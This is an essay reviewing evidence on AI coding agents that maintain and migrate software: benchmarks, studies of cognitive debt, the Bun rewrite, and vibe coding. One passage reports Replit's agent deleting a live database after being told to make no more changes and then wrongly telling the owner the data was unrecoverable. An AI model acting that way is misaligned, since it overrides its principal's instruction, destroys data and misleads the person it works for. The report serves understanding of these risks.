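Over 1,996 pairs of attempts, agents' success rate on the later changes was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. When the program also had to pass the tests for all the earlier changes, starting from their own code lowered the success rate from 33.6 to 19.6 per cent, a gap of 14.0 points. At the first change, where both attempts started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance does not explain the result.

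The main cause was earlier test failures rather than untidy code. In about two thirds of the later attempts, the agent's own code failed at least one earlier test before the new work began, and agents ended with every test passing in only 1.9 per cent of these cases. In the remaining third, where the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, agents succeeded about as often from their own code (56.6 per cent) as from the developers' code (54.3 per cent).

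In one example, the agent worked on a library that reads lists of changes to files, and had to add a function that accepts such a list as text. Its code lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, and the hidden tests failed. The agent was then asked to make another part of the library accept text as well. It copied the faulty method from its own earlier code and failed again. When the same agent started from the developers' version, it used the correct method and passed.

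Another example suggests that passing tests is not always enough. A library for scheduling tasks used a name that Python 3 no longer recognises. The developers defined the old name once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the lines that its task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. By the third change, the project had gained new code that used the old name, so the agent's version failed in places unrelated to the request. This is ordinary technical debt, but the experiment exaggerates it because the new code came from developers working on their own version, where the old name still worked. People working on the agent's version would have seen the error at once.

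Three small changes, typically 17 lines each, may also be too few for poor structure to matter. Pan and colleagues therefore give stronger evidence about what hinders agents early on (unrepaired faults) than about what might hinder them after a hundred changes.

### Faults that agents do not notice

Stronger models have the same difficulty. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents at the Chinese company Tencent, including one built on Tencent's Hunyuan model. Each of the 73 tasks followed one feature of a real project through two to ten stages. The agent kept its conversation from one stage to the next, unlike in SlopCodeBench, so it had a record of its earlier work.

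Opus 5.5, the best performer, passed 83.6 per cent of the first stages but completed only 49.3 per cent of the features. The figures for all ten agents together were 62.7 and 28.5 per cent. Agents met the new requirements of a stage 70.2 per cent of the time if they had passed the previous stage and 22.6 per cent of the time if they had failed it. Part of that difference is due to weaker agents failing more often at every stage, but Wang and colleagues traced 73 per cent of the later failures at least partly to an earlier fault.

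Agents seldom broke something that worked. When the finished feature did what it should, only 3.3 per cent of the programs had lost older behaviour. The problem was that in 94.9 per cent of the stages after a failure, the agent never noticed that its earlier work was wrong. Wang and colleagues used three language models to judge this from the records of the agents' work. A person who checked 60 cases without seeing the models' verdicts agreed with them on 56. Agents noticed the failure in 50 cases and repaired it in 34 of them.

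The agents wrote and ran their own tests, but these were a weak guide to whether the code worked. Of the stages that ended with the agent's tests passing, only 52.7 per cent passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, hardly more than the 50.4 per cent for all stages. An agent that misreads a requirement will write the same misreading into its test. When their own tests failed at the end, agents usually blamed an unrelated or earlier problem, and they checked that explanation against the original code in only 7 per cent of cases.

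Both experiments leave out help that an agent would get in a well-run project. Most professional teams keep the tests for earlier features with the code, so an agent can run them before it finishes. Pan's and Wang's agents could not see those tests, and they had no users to report faults. Ruth's situation is closer to the experiments because the sports club has no test suite. Her agent has only the tests it thinks of itself, and it may be months before anyone opens the emergency-number screen and can report a fault.

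### Does clean code help an agent?

If agents do the maintenance, owners may wonder whether tidy code is still worth paying for. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) compared agents on tidy and untidy versions of the same program. They work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, and used SonarQube's warnings to measure tidiness.

The study used six pairs of programs that behaved alike. For three pairs, an agent took one of SonarSource's own tidy programs and made it worse, for example by copying logic into several places and leaving in unused code. For the other three, an agent cleaned up a public project that had many warnings. Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times each on both versions of the programs, for a total of 660 attempts.

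The agent passed 91.3 per cent of the hidden tests on the tidy versions and 92.1 per cent on the untidy ones, so tidiness made little difference to correctness. On tidy code it used 7 to 8 per cent fewer tokens and returned 34 per cent less often to files it had already edited. Most of the saving came from tasks that involved several parts of a program. In tasks centred on one very complicated function, the saving disappeared, probably because the clean-up had split the function into many small ones and the agent had to find its way among them.

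An agent's costs also vary widely by chance. In a typical group of ten attempts at the same task, the most expensive used about two and a half times as many tokens as the cheapest, and on 11 of 27 tasks the tidy version cost more. If a change costs $2, a saving of 7.5 per cent is worth 15 cents, so a clean-up would take a long time to pay for itself. SonarSource had an interest in finding a larger benefit, which makes its failure to find an effect on correctness more believable.

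These were single changes by one model, so they cannot rule out an effect that builds up over years. They do count against a strong version of Fowler's view that badly structured code makes changes harder for LLMs too, because at this scale the agent used only slightly more resources on such code and got the same result.

### Agents at work on real systems

Outside the laboratory, agents already change a lot of agent-written code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that by mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code entering Anthropic's production systems, up from a few per cent before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic's leadership estimated that the share was more than 90 per cent when scripts and experimental code were included. At that rate, many of Claude's changes must be to its own earlier code, and the company's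 products continue to work. But Anthropic sells Claude, and its figures do not measure the human effort behind each change.

Migrations, in which a team moves a program to another language or platform, provide more detailed evidence. The largest documented example is Bun, a popular set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that he used an early version of Anthropic's Fable 5 model for much of the rewrite. Bun was originally written in Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and their mistakes in doing so had caused many bugs. Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's estimate that a rewrite would take a small team a full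 year.

Agents did it in less than two weeks. Anthropic describes the steps:

1. Sumner and Claude wrote a rulebook for turning Zig constructions into Rust.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial, which exposed two serious faults in the rules, and then threw the translations away.
3. Many agents translated all 1,448 files in parallel while others reviewed the results. When reviewers kept finding the same mistake, the remedy was to add a rule and generate the affected files again.
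4. Agents worked through the compiler's errors, then the crashes, then the failures in Bun's test suite.

The new version of Bun had over a million lines and passed the whole existing test suite before Sumner adopted it. Nineteen regressions appeared afterwards, and the team has fixed them. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Willison (2026) explains that people could trust a change too large to read because the tests contained a million assertions (individual checks) and did not depend on the language Bun was written in. Claude Code has used the new version since June 2026, and Willison reports that hardly anyone noticed.

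Andrew Kelley is less impressed. He created Zig, which lost a prominent user when Bun moved to Rust. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he says that Bun's code was full of "hacks on top of hacks" long before AI wrote any of it. If he is right, the translation carried many of those hacks into Rust, because it kept the old structure.

Old business systems rarely have tests like Bun's. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Claude Code with Opus 4.6 move 12 features of a shopping-centre management system from Visual Basic 6 to C#. More than 200 clients use the system. Alves, who maintains it, first listed the 331 business rules and database operations in the old code. The agent then got one prompt per feature and no further help.

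The new features reproduced 70 per cent of the 331 items. The figure was 92 per cent for simple features, such as a screen for maintaining a list of colours, and 47 per cent for the two most complex, one of which was a purchase request with several levels of approval. The 12 sessions took 59 minutes in total and cost about $50. A programmer would normally test and correct such a first draft, and newer models might do better. But a purchasing system with half its rules missing would be dangerous if nobody had made the list of items, because many of the screens would look right.

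Most published accounts of modernising COBOL with AI come from companies that sell the service. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) argues that owners kept their old systems because understanding them cost more than rewriting them, and that AI reverses this. Microsoft's *How We Use AI Agents for COBOL Migration and Mainframe Modernization* (2025) also lists the loss of institutional knowledge among the main difficulties. According to AWS's *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world*, the financial technology firm Fiserv finished a project in 17 months that would otherwise have taken 29 or more. AWS recommends analysing the old programs with conventional, rule-based tools first and using AI to speed up the rest. The 29-month figure is weak evidence because it is a vendor's estimate, but 17 months is believable, and it suggests that producing the new code is a small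 part of replacing a system like Fiserv's.

### Code as something to throw away

Some people conclude from cases like Bun that maintenance is becoming unnecessary. If an agent can rewrite a program in days, its owner can let the code decay and have an agent write a new version when the old one becomes troublesome. Technical debt would then not matter, because nobody would keep the code long enough for its flaws to cause much extra work. Naur also preferred starting afresh to reviving a dead program, and he thought it would cost no more.

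Anthropic's other main example supports part of this. Mike Krieger, who helps lead its Labs group, moved an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. He ran the whole migration, threw away the result, improved the rules and ran it again, keeping only the third version. Few managers would have allowed that when such code took people months to write. If the worst outcome is a discarded attempt, it also makes sense to try rewrites that nobody would have risked before.

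Krieger could discard the translated code because he still had the old program. He ran seven realistic scenarios through both versions and treated any difference as a fault. Bun's old Zig code and test suite served the same purpose. Both projects translated code whose behaviour was already settled, instead of starting from a description in English. An owner who threw away the old program and the tests as well would be left with a request like the one Ruth typed, which does not mention the order of the federation's columns.

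Rewriting also seems too expensive to replace ordinary changes. GPT-6 Astra's best run on SlopCodeBench cost $3.87 per checkpoint. Changes to a program as large as Bun would cost more, but even at ten times that price, the $165,000 price of the rewrite would pay for over 4,000 of them. A team would therefore rewrite only occasionally and have a million lines of Rust to maintain in between. Rewrites may get cheaper, but single changes probably will too.

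The argument is much stronger for small programs. An agent could rebuild the club's 900 lines for a few dollars, and many of the programs that people now make by prompting have one user and a short life. If the new version gets a detail wrong, that user will notice and say so. Ruth could make even the club's program safe to replace by keeping last year's export file and a list of what the program must never get wrong, and having the agent check every new version against them. She would have to update the list whenever the club or the federation changed its rules.

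## Who understands a program that AI wrote?

Ruth spent a year changing the club's program by hand and dealt with the federation herself, so she can list what the program must never get wrong. If an agent had written all of it from her prompts, she would still know what the federation wants, but she might not know which parts of the program provide it. Professional teams that let agents write most of their code can end up in the same position with much larger programs.

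### Cognitive debt and comprehension debt

Programmers call this gap in understanding "cognitive debt" or "comprehension debt", and many use the two terms interchangeably. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) traces the first term to a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues, who recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found the weakest connectivity in those who used ChatGPT. By October 2025 the term had reached programming, in a passage about careless colleagues that Willison (2025) posted on his blog. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, made it much better known in February 2026, though she described it as already "gaining traction" (Storey, 2026).

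*Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) credits the term "comprehension debt" to the software trainer Jason Gorman, who used it to mean the time a team will later need to understand its code before it can safely change it. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defines the term as the gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person understands.

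Technical debt, such as a tax rate typed into forty places, is in the code, where people and analysis tools can find it. Suppose an agent puts the rate in one place, but nobody on the team knows that credit notes must use the rate from the date of the original invoice. The code may be tidy and pass every test, and the gap in the team's knowledge shows only when somebody has to change how credit notes work. The idea is older than its names, since Cunningham had already explained technical debt as the gap between a program and its team's understanding of the subject.

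Storey's main example is a team of students building a product for an entrepreneurship course. By about the eighth week, they could not make simple changes without breaking something else. They blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) adds "intent debt" to the diagnosis, which means that nobody has written down the goals and reasons behind a program. The club had this debt as long as the federation's column order was only in Ruth's head.

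A program can be safe to change even if no one person understands all of it. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, point out that one person's ignorance does no harm if a colleague knows what they don't. They reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and discussions in which practitioners reported harder debugging and more fragmented knowledge within teams. These are opinions and experiences, and many respond to Storey's post, so they cannot show how common the problems are.

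Some programmers reply that cognitive debt is only poor engineering, which clear specifications and careful reviews would prevent. Storey (2026) agrees in principle, but argues that AI has made adding to a program so easy that even disciplined teams must slow down to keep understanding it.

### What people learn from code they did not write

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI affects learning. They recruited 52 people who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept printing the seconds while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. All the participants then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without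 AI.

People with the assistant averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz, and those without it about 65 per cent. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports a gap of 17 points, but the difference in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 per cent. The assistant saved an average of two minutes, which may be due to chance, though four of the 26 people without it ran out of time and nobody with it did. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors. People without the assistant made more errors during the task and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice.

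Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted 24 of them into six groups:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then left the coding to the assistant | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had the assistant find or check for errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
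| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts did as well on the quiz as those who worked without AI, and took no longer. This suggests that what people ask for matters more than whether they use AI. But the groups were very small and people chose their own methods, so those who asked about concepts might have learned more anyway. The study came from Anthropic, which sells an AI assistant, and this makes a result unfavourable to AI more believable.

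*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents left people with a poorer understanding of the programs they had made. Its experiment is closer to maintenance than learning a library is, because it tested people's understanding of their own programs. In it, 54 computer science students built a web version of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. Some had an agent that edited their files. The rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

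The agent users' games met more of the requirements, but the users scored much lower on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained or what a given change would do. All the students then had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button, with only the limited chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better because they started from better programs. When Balepur and colleagues allowed for that, the agent users did worse.

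Six of the agent users asked the agent to explain the code, and they averaged 64 per cent on the questions, about the same as those who pasted the instructions into their prompts. The seven who approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78 per cent, but they already knew more about web programming. So Shen and Tamkin's result about asking for explanations did not recur here, though both groups are too small to settle the question. People may also ask for an explanation because they are already confused.

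Oertel and colleagues measured the debt in minutes. Their 35 participants included students and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The experimenters then put small errors, such as a minus in place of a plus, into all three methods, with four in each of the participant's own and five in a ready-made version of the third. The participants did not know in advance that they would have to find them.

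| | Written by hand | Written with the chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

The chatbot saved ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of searching, which is worthwhile unless one of the missed errors matters. People did not use the saved time to test more. One participant said "That's a problem for my future self" about a generated solution that passed its tests.

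The participants understood code from the chatbot much better than code they had never seen, and only a little worse than their own. They did better with their own code partly because they remembered it. They said they remembered the original for 59 per cent of the errors they found in handwritten code, compared with 34 per cent in code from the chatbot. After a year, much of that memory would be gone in both cases. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how much people still understand when a real request for change arrives.

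There is some evidence on the other side. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those who had previously had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when tested without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were mostly among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. People who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. This experiment may not have involved programming, but its pattern resembles Shen and Tamkin's.

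A working program is also an unreliable sign that its maker understands it. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use GitHub Copilot's agent on an unfamiliar program. For eight of them, performance and understanding matched. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, and one passed few but explained it well. The groups that relied most on the agent's own checks did the least testing by hand. The study is too small to be more than an illustration, but a manager who saw only the test results would have misjudged how well two of the developers understood their solutions.

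### People who cannot program

Professionals can at least read the code if they have to. *Vibe Coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) examines about eight and a half hours of video, found in the spring of 2025, of people who built software with AI and talked about what they were doing. One made a website with user accounts and payments to help international students apply for jobs. Another added member features to an existing gaming site.

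Vibe coders spent most of their work repeating a cycle in which they wrote a prompt, skimmed the generated code, tried the program, and then wrote another prompt or edited the code by hand. Their prompts ranged from vague wishes to detailed technical instructions. Sarkar and Drosos concluded that vibe coding still requires expertise, but for different tasks. People needed it to choose what information to give the AI, to recognise bad code at a glance, and to decide when to take over.

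Everyone in these videos could program to some extent, so the videos show where expertise helps but not how people manage without any. A person who cannot read code can still try the program and describe what is wrong, but cannot take over if the AI keeps failing to fix a fault.

Some faults don't show when the owner tries the program. Lovable, a Swedish service, turns descriptions into websites. Many of these sites keep their data in an outside database that each visitor's browser contacts directly, so rules inside the database have to state who may read which records. In May 2025 the news site Semafor reported that an employee of Replit, a rival service, had examined 1,645 sites made with Lovable and found that 170 let anyone read information about their users. The exposed data included names, email addresses, financial details and secret keys for other services.

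An owner who knew that rules were missing could ask Lovable to write them. But the site looked the same with or without them, just as Microsoft's Power Apps portals looked the same with table permissions on or off. Lovable had added a security check by then, but according to the Replit employee it tested only whether rules existed, not whether they worked. An owner who could not read the rules could easily have mistaken a passed check for proof that the site was safe.

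Two months later, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that he could not get the data back, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

Lemkin could repair the damage without programming because Replit had kept a copy. He could not fix the cause, because his instruction was only a sentence in a conversation and he had no way to make the agent follow it. Replit then announced that it would keep the live database separate from the one its agent works on, which protects all its customers, including Lemkin, who went on using it. A vendor can take over part of the maintenance in this way, as low-code vendors do.

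Other people have also kept changing programs they made this way. In *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026) examined 335 GitHub projects whose makers described them as vibe-coded. The median project had 35 commits and a quarter had at least 134, so many went well beyond a single prompt. They left out archived projects and those with fewer than five stars, which removed many abandoned projects.

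With automated tests, owners who do not read code could find out that a change has broken something. Hora and colleagues found tests in 52.8 per cent of vibe-coded projects, slightly less than the 57.0 per cent in a comparison group of similar size, age and language. About 90 per cent of popular GitHub projects had tests. The share of vibe-coded projects with tests rose from 18 per cent of those created in February and March 2025 to 72 per cent of those created in October and November 2026. One likely reason is that agents now often write tests without being asked.

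In the projects that had tests, about a quarter of all commits changed them, but Hora and colleagues did not examine whether the tests were any good. An agent that misreads a request can write the same mistake into its test, as Tencent's experiments showed, and an owner who cannot read the code usually cannot read the test either. The sample probably also includes many programmers, because people who cannot program are less likely to publish on GitHub.

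### Can an agent hold the theory?

Naur's argument that people hold the theory of a program rested mainly on a comparison with recognising faces, for which nobody can write down the rules. Computers have since learned to recognise faces very well from examples, without written rules, and LLMs have learned from a huge number of programs and changes to them. Naur's comparison shows only that people cannot write such rules, so it no longer supports the view that a machine cannot have the ability.

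His compiler case, in which group B overlooked what its own documents explained, also looks weaker as an argument against agents. A person who reads hundreds of pages has to guess which of them will matter later, whereas an agent can search them all with a particular change in mind and answer questions about what it finds. Teams can also keep notes in the project for agents to read at the start of each session, so that the reasons behind a decision remain available after the people who made it have left. Storey already describes the theory of a program as spread across people, documents, tests, conversations and agents.

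If this is right, a new owner could revive a program whose makers have all left by asking an agent about it. Repeating Naur's case with several teams would be a fair test. Each team would extend an unfamiliar program, some with an agent and the documents and others with the original programmers to consult. The original programmers would then judge the designs without knowing which team had made them.

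The best argument against relying on an agent is that part of the theory, the link between the program and the world outside it, was never in the text. Suppose Ruth leaves the club and her successor asks an agent why the exported columns are in that order. If nobody has written down the reason, the agent can only guess from the code. It may answer that the order keeps the contact details together. Ruth would have known at once that this was wrong, but it sounds sensible and would encourage her successor to move a column.

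Notes preserve the reasons that somebody thought to record. But Naur argued that nobody can foresee which reasons will matter for a later change, and notes also go out of date. Agents can write the notes with little human effort, but Storey warns against documents that make a team appear to understand a program when it doesn't. This matters less if an agent will use the notes, provided they are true.

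People lose unwritten reasons too. If a former staff member in Hobart had mentioned the correction for the starting positions to an agent that kept notes, the race might have been the right length. An agent with good notes could easily be better than a team with high turnover and poor records, even if it is worse than the team Naur had in mind.

The evidence so far suggests that an agent can explain much of how a program works, but cannot supply a purpose that nobody recorded. Learning how the program works is the larger job for a newcomer to a big system, but mistakes about its purpose are more dangerous, because the agent's answers about purpose will sound just as confident.

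### Who can judge a change?

A manager who trusts a programmer relies on somebody who understands the program and will remember next month why it was written that way. If an AI agent has only the code and no person understands the program, the understanding the manager relies on may not exist. So the fact that managers have always had to trust their staff does not show, as some people think, that owners do not need to understand their programs at all.

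It became clear what the agent had left out of the new shopping-centre system only when Alves, who maintained the old one, wrote a list of rules. The best person to judge a change to a business program is therefore often someone who knows the business, whether or not they can program.

When nobody knows the whole program, several people may each be able to judge part of a change. Ruth's successor can enter an emergency number and see whether the program stores it. The federation's staff can check whether they can still read the exported file. A hired programmer, or a second agent that has not seen the first one's reasoning, can look for code that is badly structured or unsafe. But the second agent works from the same text as the first, so it probably won't notice either if a reason is missing from that text.

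Storey suggests that teams require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before the team releases it. A professional team can follow this rule if it accepts slower releases. The sports club cannot, because it may have nobody who can read code. It can instead test each change on a copy of the data and keep a backup, so that it can go back to the old version if a member reports a mistake. A backup would not help if a stranger copied the children's ages and emergency numbers, and no member would notice the copying. If the program is online, the club should pay a professional to check who can read those records.
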